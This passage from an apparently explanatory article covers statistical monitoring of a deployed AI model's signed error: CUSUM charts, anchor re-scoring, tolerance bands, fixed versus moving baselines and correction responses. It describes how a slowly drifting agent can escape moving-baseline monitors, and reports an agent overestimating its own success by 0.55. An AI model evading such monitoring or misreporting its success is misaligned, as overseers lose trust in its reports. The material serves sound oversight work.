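|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's scores on the anchors | Same | Moved | Same |
| Model's judgments of stored inputs | Moved | Same | Same |
| Mean signed error within groups | Moved | Moved | Same |

The following order puts the cheapest checks first, and tests the grader before anything that relies on its ratings.

1. **Read the logs.** Look for anything that changed around the start date that the CUSUM chart suggests: a new version of the model or judge, an edited prompt, a different expert, a new rounding rule or a rise in unreadable replies. A match in the dates is only a lead, since several things may have changed in the same week, and a provider can replace a model without announcing it.

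2. **Have the grader re-score all the anchors at once.** Compare each new score with the same grader's old score for that anchor. This is more sensitive than comparing averages from different cases, because the differences between anchors drop out. If the change from old to new score has a standard deviation of 0.15 across 200 anchors, the average change has a standard error of only 0.011, so even a shift of 0.07 would be obvious. Look at low and high anchors separately, in case the grader has moved in opposite directions. Where the references are recorded outcomes, check instead whether anyone has changed how they are defined or collected.

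3. **Compare the mix of cases with the baseline period.** Use all the cases for this, since group membership doesn't require an audit. Then compute the mean error in each group and the reweighted average. If the groups' errors are unchanged and the reweighted average is back at the baseline, the mix explains the alarm.

4. **Run the stored inputs through the monitored model again.** Include the whole system around it, because a new prompt or an altered document collection can change its judgments as much as a new version can. If the judgments have moved, so has the model. If they have not, and the grader is also steady, but the errors within groups have still shifted, the likeliest explanation is a new kind of case that the groups don't separate. Reading the audited cases with the largest errors is then the quickest way to find it.

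More than one cause can be at work, so the operator should check for the others even after finding one, and add up their effects. Suppose the mean signed error has fallen by 0.10. If the anchors show that the judge now scores 0.04 higher on cases like the live ones, that accounts for 0.04 of the fall. If the new mix accounts for another 0.02, the model can have contributed at most the remaining 0.04, subject to the noise in all three estimates. With 50 audited cases and a sigma of 0.20, the fall has a standard error of 0.03, so the operator would need more audits before concluding that the model had changed.

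## Which baseline should the monitor use, and what should follow an alarm?

Even after the operator traces an alarm to the model, what to do next depends on the baseline. A chart that measures errors from their mean at launch shows whether the bias has changed, but not whether it was acceptable to begin with. Gemini 3 Pro overestimated its success by 0.55 after an attempt. If an operator deployed that agent with +0.55 as the baseline, the chart would raise no alarm as long as the agent remained equally overconfident.

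### Setting a tolerance band

A tolerance band is the range of mean signed errors that the operator can live with, whatever the mean was at launch. Testing against a band and testing for change can give different answers:

| Mean error at launch | Mean error now | Changed since launch? | Outside a band of −0.03 to +0.09? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 | +0.15 | No | Yes |
| +0.07 | −0.02 | Yes | No |
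| 0 | −0.10 | Yes | Yes |

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that only harmful changes deserve a warning. For example, a model that separates the classes well can remain accurate even if one class falls from 70% to 30% of cases. Their sequential test raises an alarm when a model's average loss exceeds its level before deployment by more than a set tolerance. The operator can instead set an absolute limit, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

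Both tests are worth running for directional bias, but their alarms need different responses. A change inside the band needs no correction, but it may be the first sign that a provider has replaced the model, so the operator should at least read the logs.

The limits of the band should come from the harm that a bias does. With the operator's review threshold of 0.50, and the same mix of dangerous and harmless cases as before, the effects are these:

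| Mean signed error | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases that go unreviewed | 31% | 23% | 20% | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| Harmless cases sent to review | 7% | 11% | 13% | 16% | 23% | 29% |

Suppose the operator will accept at most 20% of dangerous cases going unreviewed, and the reviewers can handle up to 30% of the harmless ones. The band then runs from −0.03 to about +0.09. It is lopsided because the operator minds a missed danger more than a wasted review. An unbiased model is close to the lower limit, so this operator might add 0.03 to every score to put the model in the middle of the band.

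The model should pass this test before launch. If its true mean error is 0, the nearer limit is 0.03 away, and the operator needs about 180 audited cases for that distance to equal two standard errors. Adding the extra 0.03 doubles the distance, so about 45 cases are enough.

A CUSUM chart can monitor the band directly. For the lower limit, the operator chooses a mean that is clearly unacceptable, say −0.10, and puts the chart's dividing line halfway between it and the limit, at −0.065:

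lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − (signed error + 0.065) / 0.20)

With a threshold of 10.8, a model exactly at the limit of −0.03 sets off the chart about once in 1,000 cases. An unbiased model does so about once in 11,000 cases, or three years of audits. However, this chart is slower to detect bias than one that tests for any departure from zero. It takes about 52 cases to detect a mean of −0.10, compared with 31 for the other chart.

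An absolute band also has the advantage that its limits don't depend on a baseline, whereas a badly estimated baseline can distort a tolerance measured from launch. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for error in the baseline by comparing a lower confidence bound on the current loss with an upper confidence bound on the original loss. If the launch estimate of the mean signed error comes from 200 audited cases, two standard errors add about 0.03 to the tolerance, which is as much as the whole lower side of the absolute band.

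### How a moving baseline absorbs drift

Some monitors compare each new value with an average of recent ones. This is convenient, because nobody has to decide when to update the baseline, but it hides a slow ramp. Suppose the mean error changes by r with every case:

1. At case t, the mean error is r × t.
2. The w cases before it have means of r(t − 1), r(t − 2) and so on, down to r(t − w).
3. The numbers from 1 to w average (w + 1) / 2, so the moving baseline is at r × (t − (w + 1) / 2).
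4. The visible departure is the difference, r(w + 1) / 2.

The case number t has dropped out, so once the window lies entirely within the ramp, the departure stops growing however long the ramp lasts. With r at 0.001 sigma and a window of 200 cases, it stays at about 0.1 sigma. In the running example that ramp amounts to 0.002 a day:

| Cases since the ramp began | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
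|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of audits | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Departure from a fixed baseline | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Departure from a moving baseline | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

After 2,000 cases the total bias is 2 sigma, or 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model is close to useless. The three-sigma rule, measured from the moving baseline, would still raise an alarm only about every 350 cases, compared with every 370 without drift. A CUSUM chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8 would do somewhat better, with alarms on the affected side roughly every 260 cases instead of every 740, by Siegmund's formula. But an operator who checked one of these alarms with a fresh audit against the same moving baseline would find a departure of 0.02 and probably dismiss the alarm as false. With a fixed baseline, the same CUSUM chart would raise an alarm after roughly 200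 cases, when the bias was about 0.04.

A longer window makes more of the ramp visible. With a window of 1,000 cases, the departure settles at 0.5 sigma, but the baseline takes 100 days to adapt to a change the operator has accepted. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review, describes a similar dilemma for detectors that compare two windows of data.

The monitor at Target shows the problem with real settings. Every four hours, Nesen and colleagues compare the latest average score, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the average for the past 7 days. A fall of 1.5 points triggers a warning. To catch slower declines, they also compare the 7-day average with a 30-day average, and a gap of 1 point triggers a warning. But both averages fall during a steady decline. The 7-day average reflects the level about 3.5 days ago and the 30-day average reflects the level 15 days ago, so they differ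 by only 11.5 days' worth of decline. Scores would have to fall by about 2.6 points a month for the gap to reach 1 point. A fall of 1 point a month would produce a gap of 0.4 and trigger neither score check, even after three months. A separate check on the share of low scores might still catch it.

### Why not fix the baseline for good?

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows how both fixed and moving baselines can fail. The study simulated groups of AI agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of which had correct answers that changed over time. A control chart tracked a single number summarising how the group's responses had shifted. With limits fixed from an early period, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned new answers, which they were supposed to do. Limits based on the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms.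 But when one agent gradually began to give bad answers, the moving limits could adjust to the change without raising an alarm, while the other agents became less accurate.

Helm and colleagues also proved that moving limits can reveal even a sudden, lasting shift only until the window has filled with shifted values. The same is true of a CUSUM chart whose baseline moves. Their proof that slow harmful change can escape moving limits assumes, among other things, that normal values are independent and keep the same distribution, which they acknowledge was not true of their simulation. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and catch every slow adversary.

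The trade-off is milder for signed errors. Helm and colleagues monitored the agents' behaviour, which should change when the world does. But if the world becomes riskier, a good model's scores and the expert's ratings rise together, so the mean signed error should stay the same. Legitimate changes, such as a new rating guideline or a model upgrade that the operator has tested and accepted, can still shift the error, but they are occasional and have known dates. A fixed baseline that the operator deliberately resets after such changes is therefore the better default.

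### Keeping both baselines

A moving baseline is still useful as a second chart. *Q-TRACE* (2026), on detecting attacks on quantum encryption links, compares recent measurements with both a fixed baseline, taken when the link was commissioned, and a moving one, made up of the 48 measurement windows just before. Harmless drift makes the fixed comparison less sensitive over time, but sudden changes still show clearly in the moving one. Changes too slow for the moving comparison to detect eventually appear in the fixed one. For an operator with ten audits a day, the second chart mainly helps to date a new change on top of an old, tolerated offset, and its false alarms add to the total.

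A compromise is to let the baseline move only while nothing seems wrong. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) does this for a model's squared errors. Its baseline is a slow average that stops updating when a faster average differs from it by more than a small margin, so a sustained drift freezes the baseline at its old level. This method would still miss the ramp in the table if applied to signed errors. An average of 50 cases has a standard error of 0.03, so the margin could hardly be smaller than about 0.05, and the ramp never separates the two averages by more than 0.02.

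Resetting the baseline by hand needs rules too. NHS England's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for hospital managers, recommends recalculating the limits only if the answer to three questions is yes:

- Has the process changed by a statistically significant amount?
- Can you identify a real change in the process that caused it?
- Has the change lasted for an appropriate number of data points?

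The guide illustrates the alternatives with 15 ordinary dice rolls followed by 12 rolls with 20 added to each. A character called Shifty recalculated the limits from only four of the raised values, and the chart then flagged three later rolls as unusual although nothing further had changed. Another character, Reluctant, never recalculated the limits, so the chart lost sensitivity and could hide a later deterioration.

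If a process has become worse and the cause can be fixed, the quality-management website iSixSigma advises fixing it and keeping the old limits. New limits are appropriate only if the change is permanent. For a deployed model, an alarm is therefore never by itself a reason to reset the limits.

The operator should record each reset, with its date, the old and new means, the number of audited cases behind them, the cause and the person who approved it. The operator should also keep the original launch baseline on file and leave the tolerance band unchanged. Otherwise, the baseline can drift through repeated resets. An operator who accepts a further fall of 0.02 at each of ten reviews has accepted a bias of −0.20. The same rules should apply to the judge's baseline on an anchor set.

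### Confirming an alarm and choosing a response

The cases that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the bias, so the operator should estimate its size from a fresh random audit. With 100 new cases, the mean has a standard error of 0.02. If the mean is −0.09, a range of two standard errors on either side runs from −0.13 to −0.05, wholly outside the band, and the operator should act. If the mean is +0.02, the range runs from −0.02 to +0.06, wholly inside the band, and no correction is necessary. If the range straddles a limit, only more audits can show whether a correction is needed.

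Those 100 audits would take ten days at the usual pace, so it makes sense to pay for extra ones. Meanwhile, the operator can lower the review threshold from 0.50 to 0.40. If the fall of 0.10 is real, this brings the share of dangerous cases that go unreviewed back to 16%. If the alarm was false, reviewers see 31% of harmless cases instead of 16% for a few days.

The lasting responses differ in cost and in what they can repair:

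| Response | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean error from every score | The error is about the same for all cases and has stopped changing | It leaves noise and any differences between groups |
| Recalibrate by shifting and rescaling the scores | The error depends on how high the score is | It needs more audited cases and cannot restore lost information |
| Roll back to the previous version | The bias arrived with an update | The provider may have withdrawn the old version |
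| Restrict use, for example to some types of case | The bias is severe or unexplained | People have to judge the remaining cases |

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* argues for strict limits on false alarms because retraining or replacing a model is an extreme and costly measure. Subtracting an offset, by contrast, is so easy that people are tempted to do it too often.

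### Why constant correction makes things worse

Suppose the operator adjusts the scores after every audited case to cancel the error just seen. The model is unbiased, and its raw errors are e₁, e₂ and so on:

1. The first error is e₁, so the operator subtracts e₁ from the next score.
2. The next error is then e₂ − e₁. The operator subtracts this as well, which brings the total correction to e₁ + (e₂ − e₁) = e₂.
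3. The third error is e₃ − e₂, and the pattern continues.

Each corrected error is the difference between two independent raw errors, so its variance is sigma² + sigma², twice that of an uncorrected error. In the running example, the standard deviation of the error rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and the share of dangerous cases that go unreviewed rises from 16% to 24%.

According to the Deming Institute, the statistician W. Edwards Deming dropped marbles through a funnel at a target to warn managers against "tampering", which means adjusting a process without first studying why it varies. The engineer Thomas Pyzdek reproduces Deming's rules for the funnel in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*. Leaving the funnel alone gives the smallest variance. Moving it after each marble to cancel the latest error doubles the variance, and because the results still look stable, the mistake can go unnoticed indefinitely.

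Correcting a score by the average of n errors multiplies its variance by 1 + 1/n, an increase of 1% for n = 100 and 10% for n = 10. The effect on a daily total is larger, because all of the day's scores share the same error in the correction. If a correction based on ten audits is applied to the next day's 100 scores, that error has a standard deviation of 0.063 and adds 6.3 points of noise to their total. Combined with the ordinary noise, this raises the total's standard deviation from 2 points to 6.6.

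Deming's result assumes independent errors around a fixed mean. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* confirms the result in that case, but points out that the mean of many industrial processes drifts, and that adjustments based on a smoothed error can then help. Engineers often combine such adjustments with a "dead band", within which they make no adjustment. In a simulated run from *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (2019), a controller with two settings made 30 adjustments and otherwise left the machine alone. For a deployed model, the tolerance band can serve as the dead band. The operator should keep charting the raw scores.

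### When subtracting an offset fails

A single offset is the wrong repair if the errors differ between cases. Suppose the mean error has fallen to −0.10 because dangerous cases now score 0.20 too low, while harmless cases score as before. Half of the dangerous cases go unreviewed. Adding 0.10 to every score gives this result:

| | Dangerous cases unreviewed | Harmless cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
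| Before the fall | 16% | 16% |
| After the fall, no correction | 50% | 16% |
| After adding 0.10 to every score | 31% | 31% |

The mean signed error is back at zero, so the chart shows no problem, but both kinds of mistake are almost twice as common as they were originally. The average scores of dangerous and harmless cases used to be 0.40 apart and are now 0.20 apart, with the same noise around each. Rescaling the scores would not help either, because it would widen the gap and the noise by the same factor. The operator has to roll back, find some other information that separates the cases, or send more of them to people.

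An offset also goes out of date if the drift continues. If the drift grows by 0.005 a day, a correction that was exact at first is off by 0.05 after ten days. Near the ends of a scale, an offset can produce impossible values. Subtracting 55 percentage points from an agent's stated 30% chance of success gives −25%. Shifting the log-odds instead, as Franck and colleagues do, keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

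### What operators do now

Operators show little sign of agreeing on any of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of current practice that NIST published in March 2026, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring as "nascent". It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities.

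Participants in Rao and colleagues' study asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and said that operators need thresholds for how far a system may deviate before somebody acts. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as a barrier, along with the shortage of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. Others said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

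The study covers the views of people who chose to attend and papers published by June 2025. It does not test any method or show how many operators already have a baseline or a plan. The charts described earlier partly answer the question of how often to check. An operator can update a CUSUM chart after every audited case, so the practical decision is how many cases to audit each day. Working out how to respond to an alarm is harder under pressure, so before the model goes live, an operator can write down the tolerance band, the size of the confirming audit, the fallback version and the name of the person who will decide.
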